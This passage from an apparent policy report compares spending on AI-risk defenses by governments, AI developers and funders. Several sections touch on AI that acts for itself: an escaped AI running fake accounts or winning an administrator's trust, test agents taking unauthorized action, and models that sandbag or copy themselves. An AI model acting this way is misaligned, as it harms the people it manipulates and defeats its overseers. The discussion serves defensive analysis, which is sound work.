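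The AI Security Institute's published work offers another rough comparison. Its blog posted about 40 articles between January and late October 2026. Going by titles and labels, about nine were on cyberattacks and cyber defense, two were on chemistry and biology, and two came from the Human Influence team. One of the Human Influence articles found that the phrasing of a question affects how much a model flatters the user. The other introduced a test, in five languages, of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked.

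Cyber work clearly leads, but the number of blog posts is a poor measure of spending. The two chemistry and biology posts appeared on the same day in October, though the institute had been testing models in those subjects since at least 2024. It may keep most of its findings in them private because they would help an attacker. Cyber tests also suit short posts because each new model gets a new score, while a persuasion trial can take many months and produce a single paper. Human influence is probably a small but established part of the institute's work, with roughly as much published output this year as biology.

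Ministers have also limited the scope of this work. In the statement to the UK Parliament announcing the institute's new name, the technology secretary wrote that its work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech" or on deciding what counts as bias. The team can therefore measure how far a chatbot shifts opinions in an experiment, but it has no mandate to judge which political messages people should see. This limit may help protect it from the accusations of censorship that the American offices faced.

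### The Alignment Project and smaller grant programs

The institute's largest grant program, the Alignment Project, pays for alignment research and belongs in the general column. It began in 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 it had over £27 million for 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000.

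Much of the £27 million is not British public money. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and is the only funder whose contribution has a published figure. The other companies are Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. The public funders include Australian and Canadian institutes and two British research agencies, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The rest are philanthropies and investors: Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy. Adding the whole £27 million to these funders' own totals would count a good part of it twice.

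Demand far exceeded the money available. The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, asked 101 for full proposals and funded 60. Funding the other 41 at the average size would have cost about £18 million more. Some of them presumably deserved rejection, but alignment research seems to have plenty of researchers who could use more grants. The same may not be true of work on AI manipulation, for which no one has run a call of this size.

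A second round of the Alignment Project is uncertain. In February the government said it would open in the summer, but the AI Security Institute's website for the project, *The Alignment Project*, later described a similar program in 2026 as unlikely. ARIA runs a larger program, Safeguarded AI, on its own. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* puts that program at £59 million, nearly four times the Alignment Project's initial funding.

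Some of the institute's smaller grants do reach the information ecosystem. Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research* reported in 2024 that ministers had promised up to £8.5 million for research on protecting society from AI risks. The first phase was worth £4 million. Its subjects included deepfakes, misinformation and cyberattacks, according to Quinn's *UK Gov Scheme Launched to Boost AI Safety Research*. The institute chose 20 projects, each worth up to £200,000, but AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* presents them mainly as protection for infrastructure and systems such as finance, healthcare and transport. If a quarter of the £4 million went to deepfakes and misinformation, that would be £1 million. In March 2025 the UK government opened a £5 million Challenge Fund for preventing misuse of AI and keeping critical systems running.

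### Nvidia's computing pledge

The named recipients of Nvidia's $250 million computing pledge are universities, not the institute. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) lists an Oxford-led laboratory called BOLD, a project called SOFAIR led by University College London, and Imperial College London. International Business Times UK's *Nvidia Pledges $250M to UK AI Safety Research as Fears Grow* (2026) also describes the recipients as three university-led groups. An Austrian news agency report, trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026), instead summarizes the pledge as support for the institute.

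British cloud companies will supply $50 million of computing time a year. Adding it to the institute's £66 million budget would overstate that budget by more than half. The research covers AI agents, the security of models that anyone can download, and the safety of robots, so it fits best in the general column. Experiments on persuasion would gain little from the gift, because their main costs are researchers and human participants.

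### Britain's DNA guidance and its disinformation team

In October 2024, Britain published guidance on DNA synthesis screening. It recommended that companies check both orders and customers, and that laboratories buy from companies that do. The guidance was voluntary when published, so a company could ignore it and still sell to customers who didn't require screening.

The science department also has a small team that watches for disinformation online. The government set it up in 2019 as the Counter Disinformation Unit and renamed it the National Security Online Information Team in 2023. It analyzes public posts, looks for signs of foreign interference and can alert social media companies to material that seems to break their rules. In 2023 the campaign group Big Brother Watch objected that the unit had recorded criticism of pandemic policy by politicians and journalists. CISA faced a similar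 complaint in the United States, but the British team survived.

The team and the institute could learn from each other, because the team knows what covert campaigns look like on real platforms and the institute knows what the newest models can do in a conversation. But working together may be getting harder. The AI Security Institute's own website lists it under the science department, while its government page now lists it under the Cabinet Office.

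### What the European Union spends

The European Commission presented the European Democracy Shield in November 2025, a plan to protect elections, support independent media and coordinate national work against foreign manipulation, partly through a new European Centre for Democratic Resilience. The plan draws mainly on existing programs and has no large fund of its own, so tracing the money means looking through several other budgets.

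The EU's diplomatic service does the work most like the Global Engagement Center's. Its strategic communication teams began in 2015 with a small group that collected examples of Russian disinformation. Their budget grew from about €1.9 million in 2018 to about €11 million by 2021. The service now publishes yearly reports on what it calls foreign information manipulation and interference. The March 2025 report covered 505 incidents from the previous year, involving some 38,000 websites and social media accounts. Analysts record who spread each story, by what route and with what tricks, in a common format that other governments can use.

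This work has caused disputes in Europe too. In 2018 the service's public database listed three articles from Dutch media as disinformation. The outlets went to court, and the service removed the entries. The mistake led the Dutch parliament to call for the website's closure.

A comparison with cybersecurity depends on which programs go into it. These are approximate yearly sums at the EU level, from different years:

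| EU program | Approximate yearly sum |
|---|---:|
| Cybersecurity grants in the Digital Europe program, 2025–2027 | €130 million |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | €26 million |
| Diplomatic service's strategic communication, 2021 | €11 million |
| Grant for a network of fact-checkers, if spent in one year | €5 million |
| Proposed Media+ program, 2028–2034 | €456 million |

Without Media+, the EU spends about ten times as much on cybersecurity as on counter-influence work and fact-checking. The ratio may be lower, because the diplomatic service's budget has probably grown since 2021. With Media+, information spending is three times larger than cybersecurity spending. But Media+ will support films, television and video games as well as news, and it's hard to see how entertainment would protect an engineer from a manipulative AI. The sum is also only the Commission's proposal.

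These figures also overstate the information side's share because they cover only the EU's own budget. National governments pay for most of Europe's cybersecurity, and private companies, many of which must meet minimum standards under EU rules, spend even more. The gap between the two kinds of defense is therefore probably much wider across Europe as a whole.

The EU's Biotech Act, which the Commission proposed in December 2025, would legally require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and check that customers have a legitimate need. If IFP's model is roughly right, a law covering 27 countries could deter many attackers at little public cost, so a spending table would omit what could be one of Europe's most valuable protections.

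### Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency

Sweden opened a dedicated agency for counter-influence work, the Psychological Defence Agency, in January 2022. It started with about 45 employees and a budget of roughly 100 million kronor a year, then about $10 million. The name comes from the Cold War, when Sweden planned how to maintain the population's will to resist during an invasion.

Much of the agency's daily work is teaching local officials, journalists and volunteer groups to recognize manipulation. It also funds research, tracks foreign campaigns against Sweden and warns the government about them. Before the 2022 election it ran a public campaign urging people not to let themselves be fooled. It has no power to remove anything from the internet, and Swedish law gives it no role in policing what Swedes say to each other.

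One of the agency's earliest tests was a rumor that Swedish social workers were kidnapping Muslim children. Videos in Arabic spread the claim widely from late 2021, and some social workers received threats. The agency traced how the story spread abroad and helped other authorities answer it. Some of the parents in the videos had lost custody of their children and sincerely believed that the state had wronged them. Because the removals were real and only the reason given for them was false, a bare denial would not have convinced people who had seen the parents' distress. Officials had to explain in several languages how the child protection law works.

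It is hard to tell how much protection Sweden gets for its money. The agency can count the people it trains, but the training only helps if those people later resist a real attempt to manipulate them. The rumor about the children kept circulating long after the government responded. Nobody knows how far it would have spread without the response, so nobody can say whether the response failed or prevented something worse.

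### France's VIGINUM

France created its investigative agency, VIGINUM, in July 2021. The agency belongs to the defense and security secretariat under the prime minister and has had around 50 staff for much of its existence. Its analysts collect public posts, look for accounts that behave alike, and examine technical clues such as who registered a website. They publish detailed reports when exposure seems useful. They don't rate newspapers or rule on political opinions, and a committee that includes a judge and outside experts oversees their work.

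In February 2024 VIGINUM exposed a network of 193 websites that it named Portal Kombat. The sites looked like local news outlets for readers in several countries, but almost all their content was automatically republished from Russian state media and pro-Russian social media accounts. VIGINUM's analysts found shared technical features across the sites and traced the network to a web company in Crimea.

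The exposure was good detective work, but the network kept growing. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network about a third of the time. A site with hardly any human readers can still influence people if AI systems treat it as a source. VIGINUM's report may have helped AI companies block the sites, but such a report protects people only if someone acts on it.

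### Taiwan's volunteers and ministries

Taiwan has no single agency of this kind. Its National Security Bureau tracks Chinese campaigns and counted 2.16 million pieces of "controversial information" in 2024, up from 1.33 million the year before. In January 2024, the Justice Ministry's Investigation Bureau opened a center to research what Taiwan calls cognitive warfare. Ministries answer rumors about their own subjects, often within hours and sometimes with jokes that people are likely to share. Spending is spread across these bodies, so there is no total to compare with Sweden's.

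Volunteers do an important part of the fact-checking. Cofacts, which civic programmers started in 2016, lets people forward a suspicious message to a chatbot on LINE, Taiwan's main messaging app. If volunteers have already checked the claim, the chatbot sends back their answer. Otherwise the message joins a public queue. Cofacts can therefore reach rumors in private family chats that no government could lawfully monitor.

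Before Taiwan's January 2024 presidential election, a 300-page electronic book full of false sexual and political allegations about President Tsai Ing-wen appeared online. Few people would read it, but it seems to have served mainly as a script for a large number of videos with AI-generated presenters, which fake accounts spread on several platforms. Taiwanese researchers quickly identified the pattern. Tsai's party won the presidency but lost its majority in the legislature, and neither result is strong evidence of the videos' effect.

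### Spending per person

The Global Engagement Center's $60 million came to about 18 cents per American. Sweden's agency began with roughly 95 cents per Swede, about five times as much. VIGINUM's spending is harder to compare, but 50 employees at €100,000 each, including overheads, would cost about €5 million, or 7 euro cents per person in France.

| Body | Staff | Staff per million residents | Yearly cost per resident |
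|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Psychological Defence Agency, Sweden (2022) | About 45 | 4.3 | About $0.95 |
| VIGINUM, France | About 50 | 0.7 | About €0.07 (estimate) |
| Global Engagement Center, United States | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | $0.18 |
| R/FIMI, its smaller successor | About 120, with contractors | 0.35 | No comparable figure |

Small countries will usually look generous in a table of spending per person, because analyzing a network of fake websites takes about the same number of people whether it targets ten million readers or three hundred million. The American offices also worked mainly for audiences abroad, so not all of the 18 cents went to protecting Americans. Even allowing for this, the costs are low. If the United States matched Sweden's rate, it would spend about $320 million a year, an eighth of CISA's budget.

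### Whether these agencies would notice an AI acting for itself

These agencies all exist to deal with foreign states and other foreign groups, but an AI trying to gain power on its own might use some of the same methods. If it ran thousands of fake accounts, they would probably post at similar times, repeat each other's phrases or share servers. VIGINUM's analysts could find the accounts without knowing who controlled them, though they might then waste months looking for a government behind the campaign.

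The law could still keep VIGINUM from investigating an escaped AI. The French decree assigns the agency operations that involve a foreign state or foreign group and that spread clearly false or misleading claims to the public, on a large scale and by artificial means. An AI that escaped from a company in Paris and ran on French servers might have no foreign connection at all. It could also avoid meeting the other criteria by telling the truth selectively or by talking to a few people in private. A government could widen the definition at almost no cost, but it would be difficult to do so without giving the agency power over ordinary domestic politics.

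Private persuasion is the more serious problem. An AI that spends weeks winning the trust of one system administrator leaves no fake news sites or surge of posts to detect. Of these methods, Taiwan's forwarding system comes closest to a remedy because it lets the target ask for outside help, but it depends on the target becoming suspicious, which a good manipulator would try to prevent. Sweden's training might help a little more, since a habit of checking unusual requests with a colleague works against a human or an AI. But nobody has shown that lessons designed to counter propaganda also work in a long, friendly conversation.

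An organization that can see what an AI is doing has a much better chance of detecting harmful behavior. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorized action directed at real people and organizations. Anyone watching social media for foreign campaigns would probably have missed this, because the evidence was in the institute's own test, where researchers can go through an agent's actions one by one. The institute has since released Transect, a tool that makes records of agents' actions easier to follow.

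Outside a test, the records mostly belong to the companies that run the models. Counter-influence agencies could help if they had access to the relevant parts, since they know how to connect small clues across many accounts and how to warn the public without starting a panic. Hiring a few analysts and maintaining an agreement with the main AI developers might cost a government several million dollars a year, which is tiny compared with the cyber budgets. But the agreement would require companies to hand over evidence about conversations that their users regard as private.

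## AI developers and the OpenAI Foundation

AI developers hold the conversation records that could reveal a manipulative AI, and only they know how much they spend searching those records. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't publish full safety budgets, so outsiders have to estimate their spending from the grants and credits the companies announce, the staff they hire, and the precautions their own rules require.

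The OpenAI Foundation is a separate funder, a charity that controls OpenAI and owns about a quarter of it. That stake makes it extremely rich on paper, but it has only just begun to give money away.

### Signs of what a company spends

Cash grants are the easiest to count, but they are often small. In one round, OpenAI chose 14 organizations from more than 400 applicants and gave them a total of $1 million, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used*. Each organization could also get up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models, so the credits could be worth up to 14 times as much as the cash.

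Like Nvidia's computing pledge, such credits probably cost the company less than their stated value, and recipients can't use them to pay salaries. Some expire unused, and some lead the recipient to become a paying customer.

Staff numbers are harder to interpret. Job advertisements and team pages show that a company has people working on a problem, but many of those people also do other work. For example, an engineer who protects a model's weights from theft probably protects the payroll system too.

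A company's *safety framework* can also force it to spend money. Under this published policy, the company tests its models for certain dangerous abilities and adds protections if it finds them. The cost may never be announced. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring was adding about 20% in computing overhead in August 2026. At that rate, monitoring a workload that uses $100 million of computing would cost another $20 million, twice what the AI industry's best-known joint research fund has raised since 2023.

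Such costs can fall without any loss of safety. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that the filters Anthropic developed to block questions about weapons at first added about 24% to the computing needed to answer users. A version from early 2026 added only about 1%. Spending figures alone would make it look as if Anthropic had nearly abandoned the work.

Headline promises are the least reliable sign of what AI developers actually commit to safety. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on aligning future, much smarter AI. The team dissolved the next year, and people familiar with its work told reporters that it had never received anything close to that share.

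### What the safety frameworks cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of AI ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and speeding up AI research. It concerns only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each kind of ability has two thresholds, High and Critical.

In biology, a model reaches High if it gives meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or could do all the engineering without a person. In cybersecurity, a High model can automatically attack reasonably well-protected targets, or automatically find and exploit important software flaws. A Critical model can do this against many of the best-protected systems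 without human help.

OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what they should be. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model for cybersecurity, as it announced in *Path to Astra*.

The other two companies make similar commitments on biology but differ on the rest. The table covers OpenAI's April 2025 framework, Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, and Anthropic's policy before its February 2026 rewrite.

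| Company | Biology | Cyber | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two thresholds | Two thresholds | Handled outside the framework |
| Anthropic | Thresholds for help with weapons | Tests, but no formal threshold | No threshold |
| Google DeepMind | Threshold for help with weapons | Threshold for help with attacks | Threshold for harmful manipulation |

Anthropic's biology threshold had practical effects before OpenAI's cyber threshold did. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and weapons filters because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic had no comparable rule for cyberattacks, yet it later held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking skills. A company may therefore act on a danger for which it has no threshold, but it has promised less, and outsiders have less to hold it to.

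Most of the protections these rules require are hard to classify. Securing a model's weights is cyber hardening and belongs with the chokepoint defenses. Filters and tests fit better in the general column. A filter that blocks help with making a virus resembles a chokepoint, but an attacker can avoid it if an equally good model without filters is available to download.

### OpenAI removed persuasion and Google DeepMind added it

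OpenAI once treated persuasion as seriously as biological risk. Under the trial version of its framework, from December 2023, it rated models from low to critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. A model rated critical for persuasion would have been able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI had promised not to release a model that posed more than a medium risk, as Fortune (2025) notes, so a persuasion rating above medium could have stopped a release.

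In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead handle persuasion through the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave; limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations of misuse.

OpenAI's stated reason was its new criteria for which risks to track. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A harm is net new if nobody could have caused it at the same scale and cost with the tools of 2021. OpenAI did not explain in the announcement which of the five criteria persuasion fails.

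Ordinary disinformation arguably fails several of the criteria. Propaganda is old, its effects build up slowly, and a country can often recover from them. But an AI that persuaded people to give it control of a data center, or helped a small group take over a government, could cause harm that is new, severe and very hard to undo. The remaining difficulty would be measuring that risk. OpenAI's decision is fairly easy to defend for fake news sites but much harder to defend for persuasion that could lead to these harms.

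The framework also has a second list of research categories for dangers that OpenAI doesn't yet know how to measure, such as models that deliberately do badly on tests or copy themselves to other computers. Persuasion would have fit on this list, and including it would have kept OpenAI publicly committed to studying it. Other categories still cover some of it. The definition of long-range autonomy includes tricking people when an attack requires it, and the category for undermining safeguards includes deception.

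Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 added a threshold for models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as the likely result. The company said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people and how to test for it. When a model reaches one of the framework's thresholds, Google DeepMind reviews the case for the model's safety before releasing it.

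In its 2025 policy, Anthropic recognized the danger of highly persuasive models but did not think this ability was understood well enough to make commitments about it. All three companies therefore seem to have been worried mainly about measurement. Only Google DeepMind thought the tests were good enough for a first threshold.

Google DeepMind's choice to set a threshold looks better, even if the threshold is vague. A company with a threshold has to keep paying people to improve the test, while a company without one can stop at any time without outsiders knowing. But a company can easily declare that its model hasn't crossed a vague threshold. Google DeepMind's wording also focuses on people who misuse a model, so it less clearly covers an AI that manipulates people for its own ends.

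OpenAI could still put persuasion back in its framework, at least as a research category. It was rewriting the framework in August 2026 because of Astra's cyber abilities, and that would be a natural time to make the change.

### Credits for network defenders

The largest sum any AI company has announced for a chokepoint defense is for cybersecurity. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) committed $1 billion to help organizations with little money use its cyber tools. These organizations include water and power companies, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and the volunteers who maintain open-source software. OpenAI wants them to use the full amount within six months.

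The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* describes the $1 billion program as credits, access and training rather than cash. If OpenAI spends 40 cents to provide what it would sell for a dollar, the program would cost it $400 million. That would still be more than the 2026 budget of BIS, the American agency that enforces chip controls.

The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, so the full amount would be worth $20,000 to each if it all went to them. A small system may have nobody who can use it. OpenAI seems to understand this, and is starting a pilot of guided training with MS-ISAC, a center that provides cybersecurity support to thousands of public bodies. OpenAI has also met with utilities that together serve more than half of Americans.

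OpenAI released Astra in the same week. A company that sells a model able to break into well-protected systems has good reason to help defenders get it first, and the money is partly a response to a danger that its own products increase. The help is still useful, but this kind of spending may rise along with risk, so an increase shouldn't be read as a sign that society is getting safer.

OpenAI's earlier programs were much smaller. Its Cybersecurity Grant Program began with $1 million, and in February 2026 the company added $10 million in credits, according to Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with technical help.

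Anthropic's main program, Project Glasswing, began in April 2026. It gave Claude Mythos Preview to large technology companies and to groups that maintain important software, so they could find flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits and donated $4 million to organizations that work on open-source security.

The $4 million may turn out to be the more valuable part. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public list of flaws found with AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% had a fix.

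The true share is probably higher, because maintainers may repair a flaw without anyone updating the list. They may also sensibly leave minor flaws for later. But finding flaws has clearly become much easier than fixing them. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and a thousand accurate reports are a burden to someone with a few free evenings a week. A flaw that many people know about and nobody has fixed can even make things worse. More credits won't help much unless the models also write repairs that maintainers trust, or someone pays the maintainers.

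### Biosecurity and the Frontier Model Forum

OpenAI and Anthropic are each providing up to £100 million in support for Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, according to *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). Both are contributing credits. OpenAI is also providing access to its models through the Rosalind Biodefense program, and Anthropic is providing technical help. Neither the lab nor these contributions fit under chokepoint defenses or information-ecosystem resilience.

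Rosalind Biodefense dates from May 2026. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes giving vetted developers and American government partners access to a specialized biology model. OpenAI has not published a total value for the program. Such a model could be used to improve DNA screening, for example by predicting whether an unfamiliar sequence would be harmful, but the program covers public health and pandemic preparedness in general.

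One of the 14 small grants, to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, comes closer to prevention. The nonprofit, which works on nuclear and biological dangers, will study how AI developers and biosecurity experts in different countries can share information about threats without breaking the law. Its share of the $1 million is unknown, but an equal split would give it about $71,000.

The companies also jointly fund research through the AI Safety Fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in late 2023 with several philanthropies and Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It has a little over $10 million, not all of it from the companies. Coefficient gave about the same amount to Tsimerman's institute.

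The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry group, took over the AI Safety Fund when the organization that first managed it closed. The Forum's December 2025 *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million for 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals. Judging by their titles, about four of the projects concern biology, three concern cyberattacks, and the rest concern AI agents or safety in general.

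Most of these projects test what AI can do and belong in the general column. One studies whether AI helps people attack the equipment that runs factories and power plants. The clearest chokepoint project, at the California Institute of Technology, will use AI to detect proteins that imitate dangerous ones. Ordinary screening could miss a new protein that does the same damage with a different sequence. At the average grant size, the project would get about $450,000.

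The Forum had invited proposals on synthetic content (text, images and sound made by AI), but none of the 11 titles mentions synthetic content or persuasion. The proposals may have been weak, or the reviewers may have thought other subjects more urgent. Researchers who wanted industry money to study AI manipulation had one suitable opportunity in two years, and none of them visibly received funding.

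These programs are so different in kind that a single total would be misleading:

| Program | Announced value | Form | Column |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | $1 billion | Subsidized access, training and support | Chokepoint |
| Project Glasswing | Up to $100 million | Credits | Chokepoint |
| Project Glasswing donations | $4 million | Cash | Chokepoint |
| OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program | $11 million | $10 million of it in credits | Chokepoint |
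| British biosecurity lab | Up to £200 million | Credits, access and technical help | Neither |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Cash, partly from philanthropies | Mostly general |

Companies have promised more than $1.1 billion for cyber hardening, but only about $5 million of it is clearly cash. They mostly cite attacks that use AI as the reason, so these pledges fit the narrow count better than ordinary cybersecurity budgets do. The total is more than sixty times the highest estimate of private donors' explicit chokepoint grants.

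### The teams that ban influence operations

The companies' clearest work on the information ecosystem is finding people who use their models for covert propaganda. The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) describes two campaigns that OpenAI stopped in October. The Russian operators ran a fake research center in Latin America whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread widely enough that officials denied them.

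The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. They also used AI to write social media comments, but few people seem to have paid attention.

In both cases, the old methods caused most of the harm. Real people worked at the center, and real editors accepted the articles. ChatGPT sped up the work but also gave OpenAI a record of it. An outside investigator would have had to infer from the published articles that the seven journalists belonged to one operation, whereas OpenAI could see that the requests for all seven came from linked accounts.

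Anthropic has a similar team. In 2025 it reported on a commercial service that ran more than 100 fake social media accounts for paying clients. The operators used Claude to write posts and to decide when each account should comment on, like or share other users' posts. Google's security researchers have tracked influence campaigns for much longer, and regularly publish lists of the YouTube channels Google has closed.

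A ban has limited effect because the operators can open new accounts, switch to another company's model, or download one that nobody monitors. The published report probably achieves more, because social media companies, editors and governments can use it to recognize the campaign elsewhere. As with VIGINUM's report on Portal Kombat, this works only if they act on it.

These teams also look for people who misuse a model, but not necessarily for a model that misleads its users without being instructed to. The skills are similar, since both jobs involve finding a pattern across many conversations that each look harmless. But an investigator searching for foreign operators would start with suspicious accounts, and if the AI itself were manipulating users, every account would belong to an ordinary customer.

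### Manipulation tests and content labels

Companies test for manipulation in several ways. OpenAI used to publish results from games in which one model tried to get another to donate money or unknowingly say a secret word. Games between models are cheap because a computer can play thousands overnight, but fooling a model may be much easier or harder than fooling a person. Google DeepMind has also run experiments with thousands of human participants, which cost far more because the participants must be paid and the researchers have to avoid doing them real harm.

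Paying 10,000 study participants $10 each costs $100,000. Even with a team of researchers, a company could run several such studies a year for a few million dollars. Cost is therefore probably not what stops the largest developers from testing every major model for manipulation.

Labels help people recognize AI-generated content. OpenAI attaches a record of origin to the images its tools create, using a technical standard shared by many companies. The record is easy to lose, since taking a screenshot removes it. Google DeepMind's SynthID instead hides a signal in the picture, sound or text itself, and that signal survives more kinds of editing. By May 2025, Google had marked more than 10 billion items with it.

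Marking AI-written text with a hidden signal can also drive customers away. In August 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had developed an accurate method for marking ChatGPT's writing but had held it back, partly because a survey suggested that almost a third of users would use ChatGPT less if it marked text this way. A safety budget would not include this potential loss of business, although it may have mattered more to OpenAI than the salaries of the engineers who developed the method.

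Labels offer little protection against persuasion by a chatbot, because someone who spends weeks confiding in one already knows that it is an AI. Labels can expose a fake video of a politician, but only if the faker used a tool that adds them.

### Costs that companies don't publish

The developers don't publish budgets for their investigation teams or manipulation tests. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each employed 20 people to find influence operations, at $500,000 a person including overheads, the total would be $30 million a year, about half the budget the Global Engagement Center had. The real figure could easily be a third of that or three times as much.

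Even the lower figure would exceed the $5 million in cash that companies have clearly given outsiders for cyber hardening, but the two aren't comparable because only the first would include salaries inside the companies. The companies also employ security staff, pay for secure computers and guard their models' weights, and they don't publish those costs either. If internal costs were counted for both kinds of defense, spending on chokepoint defenses would almost certainly be much higher.

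Monitoring is the largest unknown. Systems that scan conversations for signs of a cyberattack could in principle also look for manipulation at little extra cost. Whether they do depends on what the company has set them to detect, and on whether anyone has defined manipulation well enough for a machine to spot it. A more precise budget would not show whether they do, but a company could publish its monitoring instructions, or let an outside auditor read them, without revealing any customer's conversation.

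### The OpenAI Foundation's four areas

The OpenAI Foundation could change the balance of private funding more than any company program. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) reports that a new tax filing values the foundation's stake in OpenAI at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than the assets of the Gates Foundation. The OpenAI Foundation had started 2025 with about $14 million.

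OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the OpenAI Foundation's program on AI resilience, which means preparing society for AI's risks. Zaremba says in *Resilience in the age of AI* that in June 2026 the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for this work. The program covers biology, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effect on young people. He says these areas are "at the intersection of large, near-term risks and immediate impact".

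The biology program covers prevention, detection and response. One of its aims is to make it harder for attackers to get materials, which would include DNA screening. Other aims include protective equipment, clean indoor air and medical countermeasures, which belong in neither column. The cyber program will concentrate on organizations that can't afford good defenses, and it fits the chokepoint column better than anything else on the list.

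Epistemic security is not one of the four, though parts of it appear under other names. Zaremba includes in model safety whether models are truthful and whether they deceive people, and wants independent institutions to check. The youth program will fund research on how AI affects children's learning, development and relationships with other people. A study of how much a chatbot influences lonely teenagers would fit that program well, and some of its findings might also apply to lonely adults. A program to protect engineers or officials from a manipulative AI would not obviously fit into any of the four.

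Zaremba draws on the history of earlier technologies. Cities burned until people developed fire brigades and building codes, and electricity killed people until they had insulated wires and circuit breakers. He also lists the printing press among the technologies that reshaped society, but takes no lesson from it. It would have been the best precedent for epistemic security, because it spread false claims as readily as true ones, and societies took a very long time to develop newspapers, libraries and scientific journals that readers could trust.

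The stated reason also counts against the persuasion route, where the worst dangers may be some way off and few organizations are ready to turn a grant into immediate impact. Coefficient faces the same shortage of organizations. A funder that waits until the risk is near may find that nobody has spent the previous five years learning how to reduce it. Zaremba does expect the foundation to expand into other areas over time.

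The foundation's ties to OpenAI could make this subject awkward, because a grantee studying how chatbots influence people would have to study ChatGPT, and bad results could lower the value of the foundation's own assets. Clear rules would help. When OpenAI itself committed $2 million in November 2026 to research on AI and children, the research teams kept control of their conclusions and could publish negative findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026).

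### What the foundation has paid and published

The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025, or 0.025% of its year-end assets. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% a year. At that rate, the OpenAI Foundation would give more than $8 billion, though it is a different kind of charity and most of its wealth is in shares that it can't quickly sell.

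Nearly all of the 2025 money seems to have gone to community groups. The OpenAI Foundation's People-First AI Fund awarded $40.5 million to 208 American organizations that December, according to the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. These grants let local nonprofits explore uses of AI and have little to do with preventing a catastrophe.

The OpenAI Foundation's giving grew quickly in 2026. By early December, it had approved $1 billion over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The $1 billion presumably includes the $750 million approved by late September.

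The share for AI resilience is unclear. Manifund found that by November 1 the foundation had still not published a list of the grants it was finalizing in June. The December total has no breakdown by program. Manifund's estimate of $250 million for AI safety in 2026 is therefore mostly a guess. An equal split of the original $130 million would put about $33 million into cybersecurity alone, almost twice the most inclusive count of explicit chokepoint grants from other private donors.

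The foundation is more open about its other programs. In September it announced more than $125 million for public health data and described several of the projects (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026). A funder can have good reason to say less about security grants, since a list of poorly defended organizations would interest attackers, but that hardly applies to research on young people or to most work on model safety.

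A staff shortage may explain some of the delay. Manifund found only three people publicly named on the resilience team, one of whom, the head of biology, joined in July. The $130 million works out to $43 million per person, almost twice the figure at Coefficient. The foundation also has no way for AI safety groups to apply, so someone with a plan for defending people against manipulation would have to wait for the team to contact them.

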